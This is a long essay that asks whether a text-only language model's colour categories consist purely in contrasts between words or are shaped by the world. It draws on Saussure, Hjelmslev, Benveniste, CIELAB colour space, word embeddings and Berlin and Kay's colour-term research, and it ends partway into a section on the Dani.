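# Are categories learned from text constrained by the world or purely differential?

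## What is the dispute about?

A text-only language model learns from written text, without images or sound. A large model's training text contains millions of sentences with the word *red*, about blood, brick, wine, traffic lights, sunburn and debt. From these sentences, the model learns where the word belongs and where it does not. The dispute is about what its category of red consists in, if it has one, given that it has never seen anything red.

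Linguists and anthropologists argued over a version of this question long before such programs existed. Structuralist linguistics, which goes back to the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure (1857–1913), holds that a word's meaning is its place among the other words of its language. Researchers in a rival tradition, best known from Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's 1969 study of colour terms, look for limits on meaning that come from outside the language. Colour suits this debate because shades blend into one another without a visible break, so something else must set the boundaries between colour terms. Researchers can also measure a shade without using any language's word for it.

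### Signs, categories and colour charts

A sign, as Saussure defines it in *Course in General Linguistics* (1959), joins a signifier to a signified. The signifier is the mental imprint of a sound, here the sound of the spoken word *red*. The signified is a concept, here the concept red. (The date is that of the English translation. Saussure did not write the book himself: two colleagues put it together from his notes and his students' notes and published it in French in 1916, after his death, as the linguist John Joseph recounts.)

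Both halves of the sign are in the mind, so no actual tomato or fire engine is part of it. A common simplification does include such objects in the sign. EBSCO's *Course in General Linguistics by Ferdinand de Saussure*, a reference summary, describes the signified as an external reality or another sign. If that were Saussure's view, every word would already include part of the world, and there would be little left to dispute.

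A category groups distinguishable things together and treats them as the same. People with normal colour vision can tell about 2 million shades apart, according to Briscoe's *Colour Categorization and Categorical Perception*, but English has only 11 basic colour terms. Some unwritten languages have two or three. A basic colour term is a short, common word of general use, such as *red*, that does not name a kind of another colour. *Scarlet* is not basic because it names a kind of red. Each basic term therefore covers many shades, which together make up its extent.

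To compare extents across languages, fieldworkers use a standard set of coloured chips from the Munsell Color Company. Kay and Cook, in *World Color Survey*, describe a set of 330. Of these, 320 show 40 equally spaced hues at eight levels of lightness, each in the most vivid version available. The other ten are neutral, running from black through grey to white. The fieldworker shows a speaker the chips one at a time, in a fixed shuffled order, and asks for a short name for each. Then the fieldworker lays out the whole chart and asks the speaker to point to the best example of each basic term. The naming task maps each term's extent, and the pointing task shows which colour the speaker considers its centre. The chips cover the outer surface of the range of colours but include few of the dull and greyish colours inside it, so the tasks reveal little about how speakers name those.

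Rows and columns put the chips in order, but they do not say how different two chips look. For that reason Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, converted the chips to CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space that the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) introduced in 1976. One dimension, $L^*$, stands for lightness. The other two, $a^*$ and $b^*$, form a plane in which the direction from the centre gives the hue and the distance from the centre gives the saturation, or vividness. The difference between two colours is the ordinary straight-line distance between their points:

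$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L^*)^2 + (\Delta a^*)^2 + (\Delta b^*)^2}$$

Two colours that differ by 3 in $L^*$, by 4 in $a^*$ and not at all in $b^*$ are thus 5 apart. Luo, in *Encyclopedia of Color Science and Technology*, defines a uniform colour space as one in which equal distances are supposed to correspond to equally perceptible differences. CIE's *Colorimetry* (2007) explains that they did not in the older colour spaces. CIELAB is more uniform than its predecessors, but not quite uniform. CIE's *Colorimetry* (2019) limits its use to colours that look like those of objects rather than light sources, and painted chips are well within this limit. CIELAB is based on human colour vision, not on pigments, so two chips made from different pigments get the same coordinates if they match to a standard observer under the same light.

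### How a model learns from text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. It does this by giving a probability to every possible next word. After "so long and thanks for", the model in the book's example gives *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, and unlikely words much smaller values. Strictly, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

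In rough outline, the training procedure takes a passage, such as "the tomatoes had ripened to a deep red", and gives the model everything but the last word. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If *red* got a low probability, the procedure slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that *red* would have got a higher one. It then repeats the process for the next word. As an example of the scale, Jurafsky and Martin cite Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. In a text-only model, both the passage and the right answer come from text, and nobody checks the word against an actual tomato.

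During training, each token acquires an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) explains that tokens that tend to appear in similar contexts get embeddings that lie close together. The later layers of the model then adjust each embedding to the sentence the token appears in. The word *red* starts with the same embedding in "red wine" and "in the red" but ends up with a different one in each.

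Jurafsky and Martin connect context to meaning through the distributional hypothesis, a theory from the 1950s that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings. Someone who did not know the word *difficult* but kept seeing it near *decision* and *steep hill*, where *hard* also occurs, could work out that the two words mean much the same. Jurafsky and Martin claim only that text alone can teach some aspects of meaning, and they add that contact with the world, for instance through vision, can make models more powerful.

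Word embeddings and the color space CIELAB both represent similarity as distance. CIELAB puts crimson near scarlet because the two colors look alike, whereas embeddings can put *crimson* near *scarlet* only because people write similar things around the two words.

### What "meaning is differential" can mean

The slogan that meaning is differential, a matter of contrasts between words, runs together three claims that stand or fall separately.

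- Arbitrary label: nothing in a thing dictates the sound of its name. English speakers say *red* and French speakers say *rouge*, and neither sound suits the colour better.
- Relational identity: a term's extent depends on which other terms compete with it. If English lost the word *orange*, *red* and *yellow* would have to share out its shades.
- Free partition: nothing outside language limits how a language divides a domain. A language could as easily run a boundary through the middle of English red as along its edge.

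The claim that labels are arbitrary concerns the sounds of words, so evidence about where languages draw colour boundaries can't refute it. Every language could draw those boundaries in the same places and still use unrelated sounds for the colours. A critic would need a different kind of evidence, such as words that imitate what they name. Saussure considered this objection and thought such words few and marginal.

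Evidence about naming could refute relational identity if it showed that a term keeps its extent whatever its neighbours are, so that *red* covers the same colour chips in a language with three colour words as in one with eleven. Agreement between languages would not be enough by itself, because two languages with the same number of competing terms might well settle on the same boundaries. Everyday English already suggests that a term's extent does depend on its neighbours. *If you can distinguish, you can express* (2025) gives the examples of red wood, red hair and red cabbage, which are different colours. Hair counts as red by contrast with the other colours hair comes in, and most red hair is a colour that would be called orange or brown on a tin of paint.

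The remaining claim, free partition, is the one that colour naming can test directly. If nothing outside language limits how colours are divided, unrelated languages should agree on boundaries no more often than chance and general habits of categorisation would produce. Strong agreement would count against free partition, once shared ancestry and borrowing had been ruled out as the cause. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, since a loose constraint also leaves room for languages to differ. Even a classic statement of the free view allows an exception. The anthropologist Verne Ray wrote in 1953, in a passage that Briscoe quotes, that each culture has divided the spectrum on a basis "which is quite arbitrary except for pragmatic considerations". Depending on what counts as pragmatic, that exception could be minor or could cover so much that the division is no longer free.

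A stronger thesis is that a category is purely differential: it consists wholly in its contrasts with other categories and has no content of its own. Relational identity is the weaker claim that a term's neighbours affect its extent, though other things may affect it too. Refuting free partition would not automatically refute the stronger thesis, and evidence from colour chips and charts cannot settle the disagreement that remains. A structuralist can answer that the eye may limit which systems of contrasts are possible without contributing anything to a term's value within the system. A critic will say that whatever fixes the contrasts belongs in any account of what the term means.

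### What "the world" can mean

The view that the world constrains categories is also ambiguous. Kay and Regier describe it as the view that meaning is constrained by "universally shared aspects of perception, cognition, or the environment", which are very different things. Colour categories may be constrained by which surfaces there are, how they reflect light, and what the daylight is like. They may be constrained by the perceiver's visual system. Someone who lacks one of the three kinds of colour receptor in the eye lives among the same tomatoes and leaves as everyone else but confuses many reds with greens. Or they may be constrained by the needs of communication. Speakers want words that let a listener pick out the right thing, without having to learn a word for each of 2 million shades, and people who dye cloth for a living may want more colour words than other people do.

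These influences can vary independently. Two populations with identical eyes might live among differently coloured things, or talk about different ones. Briscoe quotes a list of candidates that Terry Regier and his co-authors drew up in 2005: the way colours appear, the distribution of reflective surfaces, ambient light, the layout of perceptual colour space, and negotiation among speakers. They thought nobody could yet say how much each contributed. Surfaces and ambient light belong with the objects, appearance and the layout of colour space with the visual system, and negotiation with communication.

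Whether communication is part of "the world" is debatable, since it is what language is for. It counts as outside language here in the sense that the need to be understood is not itself a word or a contrast between words. But it is less of a problem for a structuralist than the other two, because a theory that treats language as a social institution can accommodate social pressures fairly easily.

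None of the three acts directly on a text-only model. The model has no surfaces to look at and no retina, and during training on text it has nobody it must describe a colour to. If any of the three shapes its category of red, it does so through the writing of people who had surroundings, eyes and listeners.

### Where a category comes from and what it is about

That chain of influence, from surface to eye to speaker to sentence to embedding, explains what caused the category to have its shape. What the category is about is a separate question, namely what makes it the model's category of *red* rather than of some other thing or of nothing. When sunlight fades a curtain, the origin of the resulting pattern is clear, but the pattern is not about the sun. Conversely, a person blind from birth learns the word *red* entirely from other people, yet most of us would still say that she is asking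 about a colour when she asks whether the traffic light is red.

The two questions are easy to confuse because evidence on one can look like evidence on the other. If the distances between a model's colour words matched the distances between the same colours in CIELAB, that would be good evidence that something about human vision had reached the model through text, but it would not show that the model's *red* refers to red. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) makes this distinction, arguing that patterns of language use will naturally reflect aspects of the world but that it does not follow that meaning lies solely in those patterns.

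Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the term "grounding" for a connection between a representation and what it is about that does not run only through other representations. A dictionary explains each word with other words, so a reader who knew none of them could follow the definitions forever without learning which colour "red" refers to. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) summarises the traditional argument that symbols need a basis in something that is not itself a symbol, and describes whether a model can learn meaning from text alone as an ongoing debate.

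### The two positions

On the differential view, learning only from text does not put a model at a disadvantage. Saussure argued that if words stood for concepts given in advance, every word would have an exact equivalent in every other language, which is not the case. For an English speaker, knowing *red* means knowing how it contrasts with *orange*, *pink*, *brown* and the other color words, and those contrasts show in how people write. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025) applies this idea to computing. It treats the meaning of a set of symbols as the shape defined by the distances between them, regardless of the coordinates used to describe it. No single number in the embedding of *red* stands for redness, and on this view none needs to. *Language Models as Semiotic Machines* (2024) likewise argues that algorithms that represent signs by their contexts fit Saussure's account. On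 the differential view, then, a model that has learned all the contrasts has the category and does not also need to see something red, because the color of objects is not part of the word's meaning.

Defenders of the view that the world constrains categories can accept the example of *rouge*, and they can agree that languages differ and that words limit one another's range. They claim that only a small fraction of the conceivable ways of dividing colour are workable, because of speakers' eyes, surroundings or needs. On this view, the contrasts in a body of text depend on things outside the text. People wrote *red* near *tomato* and *blood* because they had seen tomatoes and blood, and they used *crimson* and *scarlet* in similar ways because the two colours look alike. A text-only model would get its category of red second-hand. An account limited to the contrasts between words could describe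 that category accurately but could not explain why it has those boundaries.

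## What does it mean to say that meaning is purely differential?

The differential view rests on an argument in Saussure's *Course*, and some of its steps are much stronger than others. Saussure begins by rejecting the idea that a language is a list of names for things, in which the Latin word *arbor* goes with a tree and *equos* with a horse. His main objection is that such a list requires ready-made ideas. Whoever writes it has already divided the world into trees and horses and needs only sounds to attach to them. This seems harmless for trees and horses but less so for colours, because someone would have to know where red stops before having a word for it.

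### From a list of names to value

Saussure argues instead that thought without language is "a vague, uncharted nebula" in which nothing is distinct. The sounds a human voice can make do not come in ready-made units either. A language divides thought and sound together. He compares it to a sheet of paper with thought on the front and sound on the back, so that cutting one side also cuts the other. On this account, English speakers have red as a separate idea because a separate sound goes with it, and the sound counts as a word because an idea goes with it.

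A great deal depends on this step, but Saussure gives it little support. Whether people without words can tell ideas apart is a question for psychology, and he offers no observations, only the remark that philosophers and linguists have always agreed on the answer. If infants or animals sort colours without words, the nebula has some structure. Much of the later argument would still hold under the weaker premise that thought contains more distinctions than any language uses, and each language picks some of them. But some distinctions might then be easier to pick than others, and it would no longer follow that languages can partition thought freely.

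Saussure next separates a word's value from its signification, which is the idea it stands for. He compares words to coins. To know what a five-franc piece is worth, one has to know that it buys a certain amount of something different, such as bread, and how it compares with similar things, such as a one-franc piece. Similarly, a word can be exchanged for an idea and compared with other words. French *mouton* and English *sheep* can have the same signification, as when two farmers talk about one flock. But they differ in value, because English has a separate word for the meat, *mutton*, while French uses *mouton* for both the animal and the meat.

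The French verbs of fearing show the same thing within one language. *Redouter* (dread), *craindre* (fear) and *avoir peur* (be afraid) limit one another's meanings, and if *redouter* disappeared, the others would take on its meaning. German has separate verbs for renting a house as a tenant (*mieten*) and as a landlord (*vermieten*), whereas French uses *louer* for both. The same is true of grammar. Sanskrit has a special form, the dual, for pairs such as eyes and arms, so its plural covers fewer cases than the French plural, which starts at two.

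These examples make a good case for relational identity but a weaker one against ready-made ideas. A French cook can tell a live sheep from its meat, and a French tenant knows whether he pays the rent or collects it, even though neither has two words for the distinction. Saussure argues that concepts cannot exist in advance of language because words lack exact equivalents in other languages. This rules out only the view that every language labels the same complete stock of concepts. Speakers of all languages might still share a large stock and label different parts of it.

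Saussure uses chess to move from the extent of a term to its identity. If a knight goes missing during a game, the players can replace it with any object, whatever its material or shape, as long as they give it the same value. Similarly, a five-franc piece keeps its stamped value even though its silver may be worth less than half of that. Many French people trill their *r* with the tip of the tongue while most use the back of it, and nobody misunderstands. A French speaker could even pronounce it like the *ch* in German *Bach*, but a German speaker could not, because German has both sounds and has to keep them apart. How much a sound can vary depends on which other sounds it could be confused with.

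### Only differences, and one positive fact

Saussure concludes that "in language there are only differences without positive terms". This is the claim that categories are purely differential. Ordinarily, things differ because of properties each has on its own. Two people differ in height, for example, because each has a height. Saussure denies that words are like this. He holds that a language has no ideas or sounds that existed before the system did, and that the most exact thing one can say about a concept is that it is what the others are not.

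Saussure immediately qualifies this claim, though popular accounts often omit the qualification. The negative description applies to signifiers and signifieds considered separately. Their combination is "a positive fact", and he calls it the only kind of fact that a language has. One of his examples is a pair of French words with different Latin origins, *décrépit*, for a worn-out old man, and *décrépi*, for a wall that has lost its plaster. Once the two words sounded alike, speakers tended to merge the two ideas as well.

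Derrida for Linguists' *Writing Between the Lines*, a blog post on this chapter, reads it as having two levels. The lower level has no units, only the possibility of telling things apart, while the upper level consists of signs, which are units that stand in opposition to one another. This reading has a basis in the text, since Saussure reserves the word "opposition" for relations between whole signs. Applied to colour, it means that the concept red consists wholly in its contrasts with orange, pink, brown and the rest, while the pairing of that concept with the sound of *red* is a positive fact about English.

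### Hjelmslev's Welsh colours

The Danish linguist Louis Hjelmslev used colour words to make Saussure's case in 1943, in a book that turned Saussure's ideas into a more formal theory. Saussure's own chapter on value does not use colour to make the case. Cigana and Polis (2023) place the example in a discussion of how languages divide many kinds of continuous material, including the range of speech sounds and the functions of grammar. Hjelmslev compared four English colour words with three Welsh ones. In his account, which Withalm (2008) quotes in German, green is *gwyrdd* or *glas* in Welsh, blue is *glas*, grey is *glas* or *llwyd*, and brown is *llwyd*. The rows below show the comparison.

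| Stretch of colour | English | Welsh |
|---|---|---|
| One part of green | *green* | *gwyrdd* |
| The rest of green | *green* | *glas* |
| Blue | *blue* | *glas* |
| One part of grey | *grey* | *glas* |
| The rest of grey | *grey* | *llwyd* |
| Brown | *brown* | *llwyd* |

English has three boundaries in this range and Welsh has two. The Welsh boundaries run through the middle of English green and English grey, so neither matches an English boundary.

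The table fits relational identity, since *glas* covers more than *blue* does and belongs to a system with fewer words. But this is partly arithmetic, because three words that cover the same range as four must cover more on average, whatever the reason. Comparing two languages cannot show that a word's neighbours determine its extent. Following a single language through a change would give better evidence. If Welsh speakers adopted a new word for brown, then stopped using *llwyd* for browns and started using it for more of the greys they had called *glas*, we would see the effect of a neighbour.

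One pair of languages is enough to refute the idea that everyone draws the same colour boundaries, but far from enough to establish free partition, the idea that a language can draw them anywhere. Hjelmslev's example is also a common pattern. According to WALS's *Green and Blue*, over half the languages in the World Color Survey, a large comparison of unwritten languages, have a term that covers both green and blue. The English use of separate words for *green* and *blue* therefore needs explaining at least as much as *glas* does.

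The Welsh words also may not divide the same thing as the English ones. Hemming (2017), in *Pale horses and green dawns*, studies the many meanings of *glas*, *gwyrdd* and three other colour terms in early Welsh poetry and argues that understanding them takes more than one of the senses. Medieval verse is not modern usage, but if something besides hue helped a speaker choose between *glas* and *llwyd*, the table would reduce a richer distinction to hue alone.

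In that column, Hjelmslev also put on one line colours that vary in three dimensions. Green and blue are neighbours in the spectrum, but grey and brown are not in it. In CIELAB, greys lie along the central axis, and brown is roughly a dark orange. The step from blue to grey is mostly a loss of vividness, while the step from grey to brown adds a hue from a different part of the colour space. A three-dimensional drawing would fix this, but it would still need something for the words of both languages to divide.

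### Differences along what?

Hjelmslev called this undivided something "purport". Literariness' *Key Theories of Louis Hjelmslev* (2018) explains that purport lies outside language and has no form of its own, but can be given one. Both sound and content have purport. Hjelmslev also held that nobody can know purport as such, because knowing something already gives it a form.

This puts him in a difficult position. If people can describe shades without relying on English or Welsh, as they do when they measure a colour chip, then the shades have an order before either language divides them. If people can't, then the table has no left-hand column, and nobody can say that *glas* overlaps with *green*.

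A structuralist can accept the order and still deny that it contains any divisions. The numbers on a ruler are in order, but nothing about them determines where "short" ends and "long" begins. This reply is fair, and it leaves free partition possible. But categories would still not be purely differential, because a term's place in the order would be a fact about it beyond its contrasts with other words.

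A small made-up model shows how far apart the two claims are. Number the hues from red to yellow along a strip from 0 to 10. Let the best example of *red* lie at 1, of *orange* at 4 and of *yellow* at 7, and let speakers give every shade the name of the nearest best example. The boundaries then fall halfway between neighbours, at 2.5 and 5.5, and *orange* is 3 units wide. If $p_i$ is the position of a term's best example, the width of any term with a neighbour on both sides is

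$$w_i = \frac{p_{i+1} - p_{i-1}}{2}$$

The formula for a term's width does not include the term's own position. If the best orange moves from 4 to 5, *orange* is still 3 units wide, because only its neighbours determine its width. Without *orange*, *red* and *yellow* would meet at 4, each taking half of its shades. The model thus reproduces everything Saussure claimed about *redouter* and its competitors. But each term also has positive content, the position of its best example on the strip, and "nearest" would mean nothing without the strip. Relational identity can therefore be entirely true of a system whose categories are not purely differential.

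Without the strip, we know only that each of four colour words differs from the other three. Whatever is true of *green* is then also true of *blue*, and we could shuffle the four words into any of their $4! = 24$ possible orders without changing the pattern of differences. We can tell that the language has four colour words, but not which is which. If a concept were only what the others are not, every concept in the system would have the same description.

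So the differences need degrees or kinds, and Saussure's own examples implicitly rely on something other than differences between terms to supply them. When *redouter* disappears, its content goes to *craindre* and not to *manger* (eat), presumably because *redouter* and *craindre* both concern fear. The button that replaces the lost knight still has to move two squares one way and one square across, and that rule refers to a board. The five-franc piece buys bread, and French speakers can vary their *r* within a range of sounds that human mouths produce.

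The best structuralist answer is that the missing dimension may itself consist of differences, on a larger scale. On this view, fear is defined by its contrast with other emotions, such as anger and hope. *Red* lies close to *orange* because the two words contrast in similar ways with thousands of others, not because anyone has compared the colours. This view is coherent, and it escapes the problem of the 24 orders, because any rearrangement of the terms in a large, irregular pattern usually changes the pattern. But the mathematician Max Newman objected that enough objects of any kind can be arranged to fit such a pattern, so the view leaves open whether a pattern can determine what its terms are about. It also doesn't explain why the pattern is irregular in this particular way.

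### Benveniste and the ox

Saussure's shorter argument for pure difference starts from the arbitrariness of the label. No sound suits an idea better than any other, so a word can be based only on its difference from other words. He calls "arbitrary" and "differential" correlative qualities. He adds that if the choice of sound were not arbitrary, value would contain something imposed from outside.

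The French linguist Émile Benveniste, in *Naturaleza del signo lingüístico* (1971), the Spanish version of an article he published in 1939, argued that this route depends on a slip. To show that labels are arbitrary, Saussure points out that the signified "ox" goes with *bœuf* on one side of a border and with *Ochs* on the other. But the animal is what stays the same across the border, and Saussure had excluded the thing itself from the sign, so his argument relies on a third term he had ruled out. The slip is easier to see in light of Saussure's theory of value, which implies that *bœuf* and *Ochs* should not share a signified, because French *bœuf* covers beef as well as the ox, just as *mouton* covers both meat and animal.

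Benveniste thinks the bond between signifier and signified is necessary, because a French speaker learned the sound and the concept together and each always calls up the other. For him, the arbitrary part is that one sign and not another applies to a given part of reality. He compares this to mourning, for which Europeans wear black and the Chinese wear white. Only an outside observer who sees both customs as responses to the same grief would call either colour arbitrary.

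Benveniste's word "necessary" is probably too strong, or at least it does not contradict Saussure as Benveniste believed. By "arbitrary" Saussure meant that nothing natural links the sound to the idea. He also insisted that no speaker is free to change the link, so it can be arbitrary in his sense and still bind French speakers. Benveniste's objection that Saussure brought the ox itself into the argument still stands.

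Benveniste agrees that values are relative, and says they are relative to one another. In his view, the parts of a system fit together, and changes in one part bring changes in others. He argues that this interdependence can't be a result of arbitrary labels. If we accept his argument, we can't infer that meaning is purely differential just because labels are arbitrary. This matters for colour because the arbitrariness of labels then doesn't support free partition, as it seemed to.

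Even so, Benveniste wanted a stricter structuralism than Saussure's, one that permanently excluded things, so he was not an ally of those who think the world constrains categories. He called the question of how signs match reality a "metaphysical problem", in the translation quoted by First Things' *Arbitrary sign?*, and advised linguists to leave it alone for the time being. *První debata o arbitrárnosti jazykového znaku*, a Czech history of the controversy, recounts how his article started a debate that ran until 1949, mostly in the Copenhagen journal *Acta Linguistica*.

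Saussure's editors may have introduced some of the inconsistency. In a preface quoted in Derrida for Linguists, Charles Bally and Albert Sechehaye wondered whether critics would be able to distinguish Saussure from the editors' interpretation of him. Paskaleva (2024), in *Pre-structuralist semiology*, considers the published *Course* a rather distorted version of chaotic and eccentric ideas. Robert Godel began comparing it with the manuscripts in the 1950s, and Rudolf Engler's critical edition of the 1960s presented the published text alongside many notes. In 1996, a folder of previously unknown notes, mostly from the early 1890s, was found in a Saussure family house in Geneva. Scholars still disagree about whether these notes are a draft of a book.

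The doctrine seems to be Saussure's. In Paskaleva's account of his last lecture course, in 1910–11, an attack on the idea that language is a list of names leads into the theory of value, so Bally and Sechehaye did not invent that sequence. Gasparov (2017), in *Lost and not found*, also discusses the gap between the *Course* and Saussure himself, but still attributes to him the view that the entities of a language have no positive identity of their own, and takes this to be why languages never stop changing. The manuscripts are a good reason not to base an argument on the exact wording of the *Course*, but the missing dimension is a problem for the doctrine whoever wrote it.

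### Language models as structuralism at work

For most of the twentieth century, nobody could build a system of pure differences, but some writers now think that engineers have built one. Juan Luis Gastaldi gave a structuralist reading of word embeddings in 2021, and Vromen's *Language Models as Semiotic Machines* does the same for language models. The most ambitious version is *Language Machines* (2025) by the literary theorist Leif Weatherby. According to Farrell's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025), Weatherby opposes theories in which meaning is built up from reference to observable things. Language models have no such grounding. Their tokens relate only to other tokens, yet they produce recognisable language. Weatherby concludes that we should stop treating reference as primary, because language is first generative and only secondarily communicative and referential.

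Farrell, who admires the book but doesn't agree with all of it, stresses that Weatherby does not deny that reality exists. He also recalls his old joke that language models are perfect followers of the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, because the deepest rule of their existence is Derrida's line that there is nothing outside the text. He thinks Weatherby has given people reason to take the joke seriously.

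The joke accurately describes what a text-only model receives in training. Fluent output from such a model is also evidence against theories on which nobody can use words well without direct contact with things, but it doesn't count against the view that the model gets its patterns from writers who had that contact.

Saussure's qualification raises a further difficulty. He described two series of differences, one of sounds and one of ideas, joined by a positive fact. A text-only model receives written forms, which belong to the side of the signifier. Structuralists can say that differences between ideas affect which words occur together, so a model can recover the second series from the first. Perhaps it can, but it would then be recovering distinctions that writers had already made when they chose their words, which leaves open whether the world constrained those distinctions or they came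 only from differences within language.

One can think that meaning depends mostly on relations between words without following Saussure. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, thinks that Saussure's influence has harmed the discussion of language models and turns instead to the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak (1924–2016). Mańczak saw a language as everything that people say and write, rather than as an abstract system of signs, and he thought its governing principle was how often people use each element. He complained that the phrase "frequency of use" never occurs in the three hundred pages of Saussure's *Course*. He also demanded that linguists test an analysis by synthesis, as chemists confirm that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen by making water from them. Borchmann regards language models as a large-scale success of this test, since they learn frequencies and produce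 language.

The chemical comparison shows less than he wants it to. Chemists make water from something other than water, but a language model makes text from patterns in existing text. Its success therefore shows what is enough to continue a body of writing that people have already produced, not what they needed to produce it. The world also influences text most easily through how often words appear together, as when *red* often appears with *tomato* because tomatoes are red.

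On meaning, Mańczak is closer to Saussure than the polemic suggests. He held that most words get their meaning from their connections with other words. The exceptions are words whose meaning speakers have to take as self-evident, as mathematicians take their axioms, because otherwise all definitions would be circular. Borchmann illustrates the rule with *justice*, which a model can use correctly once it has mastered the word's links to *fairness*, *law*, *crime* and thousands of others. *Red* looks much more like one of the exceptions. This hardly matters to Borchmann, because he thinks a model should be judged by whether it has mastered the internal logic of its text. That may be a reasonable test of a language model, but it leaves open what the model's category of red consists in.

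*The Differential Meaning of Models* has the clearest formal version of the differential view. Take a set of symbols $S$, a representation $R$ of them, such as word counts or embeddings, and a measure $d$ of how far apart two representations are. The differential meaning of the symbols is then the collection of all the differences between them:

$$f(S \mid R, d) = \{\, d(R[s_i], R[s_j]) : s_i, s_j \in S,\ i \neq j \,\}$$

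In this formula, as in Saussure's account, no symbol has a meaning by itself. But the choice of $d$ can change the result a good deal. Suppose that *red* occurs 30 times in some novels and 10 times in some newspapers, *crimson* 3 times and once, and *blue* 25 times and 20 times. Measured by straight-line distance, *red* is about 11 from *blue* and about 28 from *crimson*, mainly because *crimson* is rare. Cosine distance ignores how common a word is and compares only the proportions. It puts *red* at 0 from *crimson*, since both words occur three times as often in the novels as in the newspapers, and at about 0.06 from *blue*. The two measures produce different systems of differences from the same text, and *red* has a different nearest neighbour in each. Somebody still has to decide what words differ in before the computer can calculate anything.

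Zachary Stine and James Deitrick, who wrote the paper, acknowledge this. They borrow from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce the idea that a sign stands for something *to somebody*, and they treat the model's design as that somebody. They say that both this design and the texts a model learned from constrain the geometry it finds. So in this version, meaning is both differential and constrained. They do not ask what constrains the texts.

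The thermometer in their comparison is useful because its readings preserve the order and spacing of temperatures, so cold and cool air give closer readings than cold and hot air. Someone with just the list of readings could study only the differences between numbers, but the air's temperature would still have determined those differences. Weatherby is right that a text-only model learns from relations between tokens, but it does not follow that those relations could have been anything.

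Constraints of this sort can even show up in the differences themselves. Eleven basic colour terms form 55 pairs, so a table of their differences has 55 entries, which could all vary independently if nothing limited them. But if the entries are distances between eleven points in a three-dimensional space such as CIELAB, 27 numbers, about half as many, determine them all. The points have 33 coordinates, but six of these only specify the position and orientation of the whole cluster. A learner given only the table could discover this limit without ever seeing a colour, but could not tell whether it came from surfaces, eyes, the need to communicate or habits of writing.

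## Do languages divide colour arbitrarily?

In the 1950s and 1960s, most anthropologists thought that languages divide colour arbitrarily. Verne Ray remarked in 1953 that the division is arbitrary apart from pragmatic considerations, and Dedrick (1998), in *Naming the rainbow*, treats this as more or less the standard view of the time. Paul Kay told the anthropology magazine Sapiens that in the textbooks of his student days, cultures divided the spectrum essentially "on a whim".

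This consensus had replaced an older one. In 1858 William Gladstone, later the British prime minister, argued from Homer's colour words that the ancient Greeks had seen colours differently from modern Europeans. In the 1870s the German ophthalmologist Hugo Magnus sent out a ten-chip colour test with 61 missionaries and traders, and concluded that colour vocabulary had evolved but colour vision had not. W. H. R. Rivers later ranked four peoples by their colour words and claimed that their general intellectual and cultural development followed the same order. American anthropologists influenced by Franz Boas gave up ranking cultures. The view that each language divides colour only by its own conventions probably suited them, because it implied that no colour vocabulary was more advanced than another.

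In *A Retrospective Survey of the Problems with Berlin and Kay (1969)*, a polemical list of objections, McIntyre (2009) denies that anyone held the view. He says the relativists claimed only that each language has its own system of classification, not that the system is independent of physical reality. Ray's exception for pragmatic considerations gives McIntyre some support, but the rest of Ray's sentence is a very clear statement of free partition.

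### Berlin and Kay's eleven categories

Kay had done fieldwork in Tahiti, and Brent Berlin had worked with speakers of Tzeltal in the Mexican highlands. Both had expected to struggle with the local colour words, but neither did. *Basic Color Terms and Basic Color Categories* describes why this puzzled them. If languages divide colour arbitrarily, common colour words should not translate so easily between places so far apart.

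To compare languages they first had to decide which words to compare, because any language has many ways to describe a colour. Dedrick, in *Colour classification in natural languages*, sets out the criteria in their 1969 book. A basic colour term

- is a single word whose meaning nobody could predict from its parts, which excludes *bluish*;
- does not name a kind of another colour;
- applies to more than a narrow set of things, which excludes *blond*;
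- comes readily to mind, so that speakers mention it early when they list colours, agree on what it covers and all know it.

Berlin and Kay also doubted that a word was a basic colour term if it named an object of that colour, as *gold*, *silver* and *ash* do. But their list includes English *orange*, which also names a fruit, so the rule was not absolute. Dedrick recommends reading the criteria as a cluster of signs that a word is basic, not as a strict definition.

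Berlin and Kay then tested speakers of 20 languages, including Arabic, Hungarian, Thai and Tzeltal. After agreeing on the basic terms with the speaker, the researcher laid a clear sheet over a chart of 329 colour chips. The speaker used a grease pencil to mark every chip that a given term could name, then pointed out the best examples. Berlin and Kay relied on written descriptions for further languages.

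Berlin and Kay claimed that all languages draw their basic colour terms from a single stock of eleven categories, those of English *black*, *white*, *red*, *yellow*, *green*, *blue*, *brown*, *purple*, *pink*, *orange* and *grey*. They also claimed that speakers who share a category agree on its best examples, whichever language they speak. The first claim depends on the second, because the range of colours a term covers differs between languages. A word that covers all of English green and all of English blue counts as the category green if its speakers point to a green chip as the best example. Berlin and Kay therefore held that the best examples are universal, and they expected the boundaries to vary.

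Their third claim was that languages acquire the categories in a partly fixed order. The version below follows Kay and Cook's diagram of the original sequence.

| Number of terms | How the terms divide colour |
|---|---|
| 2 | white with red and yellow; black with green and blue |
| 3 | white; red with yellow; black with green and blue |
| 4 | either green-with-blue separates from black, or yellow separates from red |
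| 5 | white; red; yellow; green with blue; black |
| 6 | green and blue separate |
| 7 | brown is added |
| 8 to 11 | pink, purple, orange and grey are added |

If a language could have or lack each of the eleven categories independently, there would be $2^{11} = 2048$ possible combinations. The sequence allows only 22: one each for two, three, five, six and seven terms, two for four terms, and 15 more if the last four colours can be added in any order.

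Not all of the claims have lasted. Dedrick concluded in 1998 that there are more than eleven basic terms, that none is present in every language, and that best examples are less predictable than the book suggested. Russian, for instance, has two basic terms for what English calls *blue*. The order of acquisition has also changed. The 2009 revision stops at six terms and allows extra routes, including single words that cover yellow and green or blue and black. Kay and Cook say that the main outlines are intact, which seems fair, but each added route makes it easier for a language to fit the sequence.

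### The Dani

In 1954 the psychologists Roger Brown and Eric Lenneberg used colour naming to defend the idea, associated with Benjamin Lee Whorf, that people's language shapes how they think. Eleanor Rosch Heider tested it among the Dugum Dani of western New Guinea, whose language has only two basic colour terms, one for warm and light colours and one for cool and dark ones. If colour names affect how people remember colours, Dani speakers should make quite different memory errors from English speakers.

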